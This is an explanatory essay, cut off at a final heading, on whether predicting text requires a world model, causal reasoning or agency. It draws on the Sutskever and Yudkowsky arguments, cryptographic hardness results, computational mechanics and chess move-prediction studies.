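# Does predicting text require agency and a causal model of the world?

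## What is text prediction, and what more might it require?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Developers set the parameters by training the network, at first only to predict text. An algorithm runs the network on existing text, compares its predictions with what came next, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the true continuation more probable.

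Researchers disagree about what a network has to acquire to do this well. Some think a good enough predictor must come to understand the people and events behind the text. Others think it acquires only a very large summary of which words tend to follow which. Narrower disagreements concern whether the predictor must be as able as the writers it predicts, whether it must know what causes what, and whether it must be capable of pursuing goals. The subject has recently reached AI policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that rival companies could use prediction accuracy as a shared measure when setting safety standards.

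### How to score a prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. After "I really like", the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and its score for the next token depends only on how much it gave to "chocolate".

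The score is the negative logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability costs one more bit. Here is the sentence again, with invented probabilities for the three tokens after "I":

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| like | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| chocolate | 0.125 | 3 bits |

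The prediction loss is the average, (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits, and a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2² = 4, so the model did as well as someone choosing among four equally likely options at every step. Raschka uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The loss is then 1.39 nats, and the perplexity is still 4.

Because the loss is logarithmic, it penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that token would have been about 10 bits, and if it had given the word a probability of zero, the loss would have been infinite. A model minimizes its average loss by giving each token a probability that matches how often it follows that context.

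The number of bits a predictor assigns to a text is also the length to which an ideal encoder using that predictor could compress it, a result that *Language Modeling Is Compression* traces to a theorem published in 1948 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tried this with Qwen3-14B, a model anyone can download, on news articles that came out after the model did. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter of English). The ordinary compression program gzip reduced the articles to 3.03 bits per byte, and the language model reduced them to 0.60, not counting the considerable size of the model itself. On *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a partly invented language, the same model needed 1.87 bits per byte.

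Bits per byte are easier to compare between models than perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, which makes comparisons across companies awkward.

### Why a perfect predictor still has a loss

Joyce's novel might have cost three times as much as the news because the text is less predictable, or because the model is worse at it. The arithmetic of the loss separates these two things. Call whatever produced the text its generator: a writer, a group of people, an experiment, a program. Let p(x) be the true probability that the generator produces token x next, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Then, summing over all tokens,

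expected loss = Σ p(x) log(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The sum containing only p is the entropy of the generator, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The sum containing p(x)/q(x) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the model's error. It is never negative, and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

If a text records tosses of a fair coin, the best possible predictor gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each and has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.75 loses 0.42 bits when heads comes up and 2 bits when tails does, an average of 1.21. Better training can remove the 0.21 bits of error, but not the 1 bit of entropy. Arora and Goyal (2023) make the same point about language in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, where they write that no model's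 average loss over a large body of text can be lower than the text's entropy. They add that nobody can tell from the loss on a given word how much of it is entropy and how much is error.

So a perfect predictor gives the right probabilities for what comes next, not certainty. It only has to do this within its predicted domain, the range of texts and situations on which developers train and score it.

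How far real models are from this entropy floor is hard to establish. Shannon made the earliest estimate in 1951 by having people guess a text letter by letter until they got each one right. According to Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, the result was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The modern method is to train many models of different sizes and see where their losses level off. In 2022 a team working on a model named Chinchilla did this with more than 400 models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula that fitted the results:

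L(N, D) = E + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains when both grow without limit, so it estimates the entropy of text. Liu reports it as 1.69 nats per token, or about 0.54 bits per character. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 nats per token, of which only 0.25 is the model's own error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reported 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base, the best publicly released model it measured, compared with an extrapolated floor of 0.593.

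The models may not be as close to perfect as these figures suggest, because the floor that researchers extrapolate from existing models may be well above the true one.

Liu gives the example of a string of digits beginning 98214808651. It looks random, and a predictor that treats it as random will lose log 10 on each digit. But the string comes from about a hundred places into π, so a predictor that recognised it would lose nothing. Better models can show that an estimate of the floor was too high, but no general method can show that a text has no hidden pattern.

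### From predictor to assistant

Developers call the prediction stage pretraining, and they call a model that has had no other training a base model. A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or more questions if the text looks like the start of an exam paper. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists what this stage teaches, including solving science problems, writing code and being helpful and honest. Raschka's rough division is that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. The prediction loss covers only pretraining, so Mowshowitz thinks it misses at least half the picture.

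### World models, causes and agency

A world model is an internal model of what the text is about. It may cover the present state of things or how that state changes. Someone listening to a football match on the radio keeps track of the score and who has the ball, which is a model of the present state. The listener also knows that the side that conceded a goal kicks off next, which is a model of how the state changes. Often the state is uncertain. If a roar from the crowd drowns out the commentator, the listener might think a home goal 80 per cent likely and a near miss 20 per cent. A predictor's belief state consists of probabilities like these, assigned to the hidden states that the generator may be in.

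A causal model describes what would happen if someone changed something from outside, as well as what tends to occur together. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the bad weather. Someone who knew only that falling barometers and storms go together could forecast storms quite well, but would wrongly predict one when somebody pushed the needle down with a finger. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, written do(X = x). The probability of a storm is high given that the needle is low, but given do(needle = low) it is the same as on any other day.

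Agency means choosing outputs for their effects on the world, so that the choices would change if the effects changed. A parent who says "the shop is closed" to stop a child asking for sweets is exercising agency, and would say something else if those words made the child ask more. A speaking clock's announcements also have effects, such as helping people catch trains, but the clock lacks agency because it would announce the same time whatever people did in response.

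Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. A person reading a barometer can predict the weather without a causal model of it, and a geologist may understand well what causes earthquakes without being able to do anything about them. An argument that prediction needs one of the three therefore does not show that it needs the others.

### The dispute

The best-known statement of the ambitious view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a network that learns to predict people could at most match them. Sutskever disagreed: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He granted that this was statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics of human text requires working out what it is about people that produces those statistics.

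He gave a longer version the same month in conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes text as "a projection of the world" and says that a network learns more of that world, at a finer resolution, as its predictions improve. His example is a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. Sutskever argues that predicting that name well requires an understanding of the plot. Yudkowsky (2023) goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting a text is harder than writing it.

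The opposing view is that such a model has only the statistics of words. Its usual slogan is "stochastic parrot", a program that strings together likely sequences without grasping what they are about. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that this view confuses the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The reply is a good argument against inferring "contains only word statistics" from "trained to predict words", but it leaves open what a given network does contain.

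A post on the blog New Savanna makes a more careful objection to Sutskever's claim. It grants that next-token prediction may approximate the concepts people use, but argues that the model can't reach the world behind those concepts, and that Sutskever confuses the structure of the world with the structure people put into their texts. The strength of this objection depends on the text. A predictor trained on doctors' case notes from 1750 would need the theory of the four humours, which is false, to predict the diagnoses. But a more accurate theory of disease would better help it predict which patients the notes record as dead a week later, because those records depend on the illness as well as the doctor.

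### Three senses of "require"

The word "require" is ambiguous. It can mean that no predictor could reach the lowest possible loss over the predicted domain without the ability in question. This is a mathematical claim that covers even predictors nobody could build, and it concerns only their outputs. An impossibly large table with the correct probabilities for every possible text would also reach the minimum, so a further argument is needed to show that a machine with correct probabilities contains a world model.

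The claim may instead concern what training rewards, that is, whether slightly improving an ability would lower the current network's average loss by enough to matter. Sutskever's novel shows how much this can differ from what minimum loss requires. Suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects, and the clues identify the culprit. A predictor that has not solved the case gives each suspect a one in eight chance and has a loss of 3 bits on the name, while one that has solved it has almost no loss there. Perfect prediction therefore requires solving the case. But averaged over 100,000 tokens, the 3-bit improvement is only 0.00003 bits per token, which is a very weak training signal. The case for detective skill is stronger if its parts are useful elsewhere. For example, keeping track of who was in the library helps predict many sentences before the last page.

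Two commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised different sides of this distinction, and both can be right. One objected that the minimum of a loss function reveals little about the loss a particular system will reach. The other replied that the essay was instead about whether the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

Finally, researchers need experiments to find out which abilities a trained network has. A network may lack an ability that perfect prediction needs, because it is too small, saw too little relevant text, or learned a shortcut that worked well enough. It may also have an ability long before its prediction error nears the minimum. Sutskever told Huang about an early OpenAI network, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the review was favourable.

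His later remarks show how the answers can differ. In November 2025 he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This describes trained models, and it is compatible with his 2023 claim about what predicting well would involve.

Chatbots go through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so planning found in a chatbot may not come from text prediction alone. To learn whether it does, an experimenter has to look for planning in the base model, which has only been pretrained.

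## Is predicting a text harder than writing it?

Patel was not alone in suggesting that a network trained to predict people could at most match them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023 to rebut this. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models, and GPT-4 had come out a month earlier.)

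One of his examples of text that is harder to predict than to write is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Somebody could write the line "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A predictor works from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the rest of the line. That is easy for small numbers. If the primes have 300 digits each, the writer's computer can still multiply them instantly, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Yet the product determines the factors, so a perfect predictor, given the rule that the smaller prime comes first, would have no loss on them. A predictor that couldn't factor would lose hundreds of bits on the first prime but nothing on the second, which it could find by division.

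Yudkowsky makes the same point with hashes. A hash function turns text into a short jumble of characters, and a good one makes it infeasible to work backwards from the jumble to the text. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. Anyone can produce a realistic line by choosing the text first and then hashing it. Yudkowsky notes that this would be enough for a generative adversarial network, a system in which one neural network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A next-token predictor's task is harder because it must predict the text that produced the particular hash already on the page.

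Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. Researchers get the results in a scientific paper by running an experiment and writing down what happened, so predicting the results section may take more understanding than any of them had. Similarly, a journalist only has to wait for an event before reporting it. People also often spend hours or days polishing a text, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in what Yudkowsky guessed was about 200 serial steps of computation.

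He also discusses mistakes. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, for example, will write 52 − 38 = 26 without trying to get it wrong. Someone predicting this answer has to know the pupil's particular misunderstanding, but may be very good at arithmetic. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a person by guessing which errors that person would make. She can play the part well without being as error-prone herself.

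In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, someone who has to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. Predicting the word that well would take enormous skill, even though saying it takes none. He concludes that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

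These examples aren't equally strong. In the factoring case, the earlier text determines what comes next. With "mongo", 20 per cent is the right probability only if the speaker's past makes the word that likely. If the choice came from noise in the speaker's brain that left no trace in any text, the right probability might be one in a million, and a predictor that assigned 20 per cent would usually be overconfident. Experimental results depend partly on laws of nature, which a predictor could learn, and partly on measurement noise, which it couldn't. A perfect predictor must extract everything the earlier text reveals about the next token, which may be a lot or very little.

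### Harder than being a human?

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Yudkowsky that the prediction task doesn't limit a system to human-level ability. But he argued that it makes little sense to ask whether predicting text is harder than being a human, because predicting text is a task and being a human is a level of performance.

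Kulveit compared the task of predicting text with a task that human brains perform, predicting what the senses will deliver next. Doing this perfectly would require understanding almost everything, because a person can look at almost anything. For example, a friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs particle, and the friend's brain needed a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions and of the detectors that recorded them. So in the limit, predicting the signals from a human retina is as hard as predicting the internet.

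One could instead set a standard for each task. Predicting retinal input well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but Kulveit found this comparison uninformative because the first standard is modest and the second is nearly unreachable. With realistic standards, neither task is clearly harder, since people can't predict text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 might well have failed at the human task.

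The same reasoning applies to any task on which people cannot reach a maximum score. One reader who defended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted this, remarking that practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of π, is harder than being a human in Yudkowsky's sense. The reader still thought the point was worth making because many people get it wrong.

Kulveit also argued that we can infer little about a system with limited resources from how hard its task is to do perfectly. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers and would profit greatly from succeeding, but this is almost no evidence of what they can do. A network with a limited number of parameters does best to use them where they improve its predictions most, so it would not try to work out the next word in a list of nonsense. Kulveit divided mistakes into systematic and random ones.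 A predictor can often predict systematic mistakes most efficiently by going through the same faulty steps as the person, while random mistakes are usually not worth predicting. A network that predicted the pupil's subtraction by following the same faulty steps would be doing something quite human. In Kulveit's view, how human a model's thinking becomes depends on its data, design and limits, so Yudkowsky can't infer an alien way of thinking from the difficulty of the task.

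Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". The commenter who took the essay to be about what the loss keeps rewarding was defending this narrower claim, and Kulveit's objection doesn't apply to it. If a network predicted chemistry papers exactly as well as the best living chemist, its loss would still be above the minimum, and a better understanding of chemistry would still reduce it.

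However, this defence works better for some of Yudkowsky's examples than for others. A network that has become slightly better at factoring still can't factor a 600-digit number, so training doesn't reward the improvement. Another commenter gave the example of a version of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a trained program wins only a third of its games, as it would by playing at random, we learn little about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Results sections are better support for the claim about training, because a slightly better grasp of chemistry gives slightly better guesses about how a reaction turned out, which training can reward.

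A different objection concerns the title. One reviewer accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim and then asserting a bolder one. The modest claim is that GPTs are trained to predict. The bolder one is that GPTs *are* predictors, and the essay hardly argues for it. Astral Codex Ten's distinction between what shaped a system and what happens inside it applies here too. People are also predictors in the first sense, because they were shaped by predicting their next piece of sensory data.

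One commenter proposed an experiment to test this, in which a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly and then predicts what a human would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing the steps that human writers take. If the direct method does better, the model must have some other way of reaching the answer. The commenter expected each method to be better in some respects, which would mean that the model partly imitates human reasoning and partly reaches answers in another way.

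### Writing a text and giving its probability

Computer scientists had studied a precise version of Yudkowsky's question long before he asked it. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) considered two kinds of program that a learner might try to build from many samples of an unknown source. A generator, in their narrower sense, turns random bits into new strings that appear with the right frequencies. An evaluator takes a string and returns the probability that the source would produce it.

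A next-token predictor can both predict text and write it. Multiplying its probabilities for each token in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Drawing tokens one at a time according to its probabilities produces new text. So a perfect next-token predictor can also write text with exactly the right statistics, but a program that writes such text does not always provide a way to predict it.

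Suppose a machine tosses some coins and prints a row of bits. Each bit depends on up to three of the coins, and is 1 if any of them came up heads. Producing a row is easy, but finding the probability of a particular row requires counting the combinations of tosses that would produce it. Because the bits share coins, the count doesn't split into easy parts. Kearns and colleagues proved that this can be as hard as a class of counting problems for which computer scientists expect no fast method.

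They also found a fast way to reconstruct the machine from the rows it prints. A bit that is 0 one time in eight must depend on three coins, because all three have to come up tails for it to be 0. If two such bits are both 0 one time in 32, they depend on five coins between them, so they share one. A learner can work out all the wiring this way and imitate the machine perfectly, even though it cannot feasibly compute the exact probabilities of the machine's outputs.

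This leaves open whether a learner could find approximate probabilities good enough for a low loss. Kearns and colleagues answered that with another source, called the Hidden Coin. In a small version, the source tosses a biased coin and prints 1, 4 or 16 for heads, or 5, 17 or 20 for tails. The heads numbers are the only possible remainders when a square number that isn't a multiple of 3 or 7 is divided by 21, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. When the source uses a product of two large primes instead of 21, the groups are far too large to list, and there is no known feasible way to tell which one a number belongs to without knowing the primes.

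An imitator doesn't have to tell the two groups apart. It stores numbers that the source printed, picks one, multiplies it by a random square and prints the remainder. This never moves a number into the other group. For example, 17 × 4 is 68, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21, and 5 is in the same group as 17. The imitator therefore reproduces the coin's bias without being able to find out what it is.

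An evaluator has to work out which group each number is in, because it must give higher probabilities to the numbers in the likelier group. If the coin came up heads nine times in ten, knowing the groups would save about 0.53 bits per number. Kearns and colleagues showed that no fast learner can build a good evaluator for this source, under the standard cryptographic assumption that the groups are infeasible to tell apart. Someone who already knew the primes could easily write one.

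In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved a result about next-token prediction itself, which applies even to predictors that were not learned from samples. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it.

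Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from a one-way function. The generator is a fast program g that stretches a random string x of n bits into a string g(x) of, say, 2n bits, which no fast program can distinguish from random bits. Mazor and colleagues considered a text consisting of g(x) followed by x. A fast program can write this text, and its entropy, which is the lowest possible expected loss, is only n bits because x determines all of it. But for large n, every fast next-token predictor has an expected loss at least about n bits above this minimum. If x has 1,000 bits, the minimum is 1,000 bits, and a fast predictor's expected loss would be about 2,000 bits or more.

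The proof is by contradiction. A predictor that treats g(x) as coin tosses loses 2n bits on it. If some fast predictor did much better, it would give real outputs of g higher probabilities than it gives to most random strings. Those probabilities could then be used to tell these outputs from random strings, which the assumption about g rules out.

The difficulty disappears if the order is reversed, so that x comes before g(x). A predictor loses n bits on x, which is truly random, and then computes g(x) with no further loss. *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* makes the same point about primes, since a predictor given two primes before their product only has to multiply them. The essay also uses the game of Twenty Questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model that generates one token at a time, with no hidden notes, cannot store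 a choice of object. For each new question, it has to estimate the probability of a "yes" given all the objects that fit the answers so far.

The essay suggests letting the model write its choice in a hidden scratchpad first. This solves the problem when the model is producing its own text, but not when it is predicting somebody else's, because the hidden primes would have to be the ones the other writer chose.

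Lin, Jaech and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that standard next-token models can't represent distributions whose next-token probabilities are too hard to compute, however much data and computation go into training them. The only exception they allow is a model whose number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

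All of this depends on the unproved assumptions. Mazor and colleagues point out that if one-way functions did not exist, a known theorem would give a fast and approximately accurate predictor for any text a fast program can write. Yudkowsky's hash example would then fail, because somebody could reverse the hash.

Evaluating text is sometimes easier than generating it. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes a class of distributions for which a learner can find an evaluator but can't feasibly find a generator. Such an evaluator can score finished strings, but it can't supply accurate next-token probabilities, because those could be used to generate strings one token at a time. Next-token prediction is therefore at least as hard as either evaluation or generation alone.

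### A writer with two states and a predictor that must count

Few texts contain hashes or large primes, but the gap between writing and predicting also appears outside cryptography. A much simpler example comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies how much memory the best prediction of a process requires.

A source has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it always prints a 1, and then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. In state B it either prints a 1 and stays there or prints a 0 and returns to A, with equal chance. Running this source requires only remembering its current state and tossing a coin at each step.

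A predictor sees only the digits. After a 0, the source must be in A. After the next 1 it may be in either state, because it prints the same digit whether it stays in A or moves to B. Let a(n) be the probability that, starting just after a 0, the source prints n ones in a row and is then in A, and let b(n) be the same for B. At the start a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0, and each further 1 changes them as follows:

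a(n+1) = a(n)/2

b(n+1) = a(n)/2 + b(n)/2

This gives a(n) = 1/2ⁿ and b(n) = n/2ⁿ. The chance that the source is in B is b(n)/(a(n) + b(n)) = n/(n+1). Since B prints a 0 half the time and A never does, the chance that the next digit is 0 is n/(2(n+1)).

| Ones since the last 0 | Chance of being in B | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
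| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 5/11 |

The probabilities keep rising towards 1 and 1/2 as n grows but never reach them, so the best predictor has to count the ones since the last 0, however many there are. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, use this source as an example of a two-state generator whose best predictor needs infinitely many states. Each row of the table contains one of the predictor's belief states. Researchers have since looked for such belief states inside trained networks.

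Infinitely many states need not take much memory on average, because long runs of ones are rare. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) reports an average of about 2.71 bits for this source, compared with 1 bit for the generator's two equally likely states. For other sources, the best predictor typically needs uncountably many states when the output doesn't reveal the source's moves between states, according to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020).

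Prediction takes extra work because the predictor is uncertain about the source's hidden state. Prediction would be easy if it could see the state, but instead it has to combine the forecasts for all the states the source might be in. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) describes the states of such a generator as not "predictive", although the generator produces the process accurately.

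No such gap exists when the current state and the printed digit together determine the next state. Travers and Crutchfield give the example of a source whose ones always come in blocks of even length. It has two states, one for an even number of ones so far and one for an odd number, and a predictor that has seen a 0 can track them exactly. They proved that if a finite source has this property and no two of its states lead to the same future, the best predictor has exactly the same states as the source.

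How much does it cost a predictor not to count? For the source with states A and B, the average loss comes out as follows:

| What the predictor keeps track of | Loss per digit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.811 bits |
| Whether the last digit was 0 | 0.689 bits |
| The number of ones, up to three | 0.6784 bits |
| The number of ones, without limit | 0.6779 bits |

Perfect prediction requires unlimited counting, but training would give a network almost no reward for counting beyond three. The example therefore supports both Yudkowsky's claim about perfect predictors and Kulveit's warning about limited ones.

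Sometimes the best predictor is small but too hard to learn from examples. Kearns and colleagues describe a source that prints a row of random bits followed by one final bit. The final bit usually shows whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, but the source flips it with some fixed probability. Anyone who knows the positions can predict the final bit as well as possible while remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. Under an assumption that many cryptographers accept, however, no fast learning algorithm can build a good evaluator for sources like this one from examples. Predicting this source's text therefore takes no more ability than writing it, and all the difficulty is in learning how.

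### Text that is easier to predict than to produce

Predicting a text can be easier than writing it. A person who tosses a coin a hundred times and writes down the results has a brain, a hand and a knowledge of English. The best predictor of the list needs none of these, because it only has to give heads and tails equal chances every time. Nobody could accurately simulate the tumbling balls in a lottery machine, but giving each remaining number the same chance predicts the draw as well as anyone can.

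In these cases the text is random, at least as far as any record of it shows. Other text is far from random but looks random to every predictor that anyone could run. An extreme case is the output of a pseudorandom generator g, which turns a random n-bit seed x into 2n bits. The output g(x) contains only n bits of entropy, so a perfect predictor with unlimited computing time would lose only n bits on it. But a fast predictor can't do noticeably better than giving every bit a probability of 0.5, which takes a single line of code. The best practical predictor is therefore much simpler than the program that wrote the text, and contains nothing about how that program works.

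So the same function can make prediction harder than writing, equally hard or much easier, depending on what else is on the page. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, each of which is one of 16 digits and letters. Suppose a writer hashes long random messages:

| Text | What the writer does | What the predictor has to do to reach the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| The message, then its hash | Computes the hash | Compute the hash as well |
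| The hash, then the message | Computes the hash | Work out everything the hash reveals about the message |
| The hash alone | Computes the hash | Give each character a probability of about 1/16 |

The writer does the same work each time, so a writer's ability is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what prediction can require.

This undermines quick arguments on both sides. The claim that a model can't surpass the people it learned from, because it only predicts them, needs a further reason, such as a limit on the network or on what training can teach it. Anyone who says that a predictor must contain whatever produced its text, such as a theory of chemistry or a human mind, has to show that the theory or mind leaves a trace in the text, and that a predictor of realistic size could use that trace to lower its loss.

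## Must the predictor match the writer's abilities outside the predicted text?

A writer's abilities can affect a predictor's loss only through the text. This leads to the domain-limited thesis, which holds that prediction loss rewards matching a writer's ability only to the extent that the ability leaves traces in the scored text that other clues don't already reveal.

The size of the reward has a formula. Suppose a predictor already makes the best use of certain clues, and a new ability would give it one more piece of information. The most that the ability can take off the expected loss on the next token is

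H(token | old clues) − H(token | old clues and new information),

where H is the entropy that remains once the predictor has taken account of whatever stands after the bar. The difference is zero if the new information has no bearing on the token. It is also zero if the old clues already provide everything the ability would add.

### A surgeon's case notes

Suppose developers train and score a predictor only on the notes a surgeon writes after each gallbladder removal. The surgeon normally works through small cuts with a camera, but in one operation in ten, inflammation makes this too dangerous and she changes to a large open cut. Each note describes what she found and then records whether she changed. A predictor that uses only the one-in-ten rate has an expected loss of 0.47 bits on the decision. A better predictor might use the description to identify the easy half of the cases, in which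 she never changes. The chance of a change in the other half is then one in five, and the expected loss across all notes falls to 0.36 bits, so surgical judgement reduces the loss by 0.11 bits per note.

If the surgeon puts the name of the operation at the top, and the name includes "converted to open", the predictor can copy the decision from the heading, so judgement no longer helps it predict the decision. Knowing that inflammation and open surgery go together would still help it predict the findings, because such a heading makes a description of bad inflammation more likely. But a surgeon has to use the findings to reach the decision.

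Her other abilities leave very different traces:

| The surgeon's ability | Trace in the notes | What the best predictor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the anatomy and the order of the steps | Almost every sentence | The same knowledge, as far as the notes use it |
| Recognising diseased tissue by sight and touch | Only her conclusion | How likely each conclusion is, given the rest of the note |
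| Steady hands | Blood loss, complications, operating time | An estimate of how good her results are |
| Calming a frightened patient | None | Nothing |

A predictor given two hundred notes by a clumsy surgeon should predict more bleeding in the next one. This requires a model of the surgeon's skill, but not the ability to operate. The predictor may also need abilities that the surgeon lacks. If each note ends with the laboratory's report on the tissue, being better at diagnosis than the surgeon would help the predictor predict that report.

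The abilities a predictor needs depend on the text it is trained on. If the developers added the surgeon's letters to patients, the text would also reflect how she calms people, and the predictor could then lower its loss by learning what a reassuring letter contains.

### Predicting the moves of weaker players

Chess is a good test because computers play far better than any person and websites store huge numbers of human games with the players' ratings. For *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues took games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525. They made nine test sets, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out each game's first moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made in a hurry at the end.

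Stockfish, then the computer world champion, chose the same move as the human in 33 to 41 per cent of positions, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, matched the human move in at most 46 per cent. The researchers then trained networks of a similar design, called Maia, to predict human moves. They trained one network for each rating band, on 12 million games each. The best reached 52.9 per cent, and within these bands every version of Maia predicted human moves better than any version of Stockfish or Leela. Each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

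Playing chess far better than someone isn't enough to predict their moves well. Strength helps up to a point, because people often find the good move. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted players of almost all levels better than weaker versions did. But letting Maia search through possible continuations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Its average perplexity was 4.07, down from a previous best of 4.67. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced a third version and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions:

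| Program | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million in all | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

The third column matters because a perfect chess player could ignore nearly everything about how a position arose. Tang and colleagues left out the earlier moves because they thought these had little effect on what people play. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they also gave the network the previous seven positions. A player's recent moves reveal plans and weaknesses that help predict the next move, even when those plans and weaknesses don't affect which move is best. GPT-3.5's place is harder to interpret because, as *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) points out,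 this general language model may have been trained on far more chess than the other programs but was not designed to play it.

A program that predicts weak moves may still contain the knowledge needed for strong ones. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating and found the best move when set to a high one. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read facts from a network's internal activity, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and the rating setting made almost no difference. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, to pick the best move. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when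 the retraining used only the network's activity at the highest setting.

Yudkowsky's analogy of an actress who plays a person without sharing the person's errors is a fair description of this network. But Maia-2 learned from players of all ratings, so strong play was part of what it learned to predict. To test whether predicting weak players is enough to produce strong play, researchers have to exclude strong players from the training data.

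### Playing better than every player in the data

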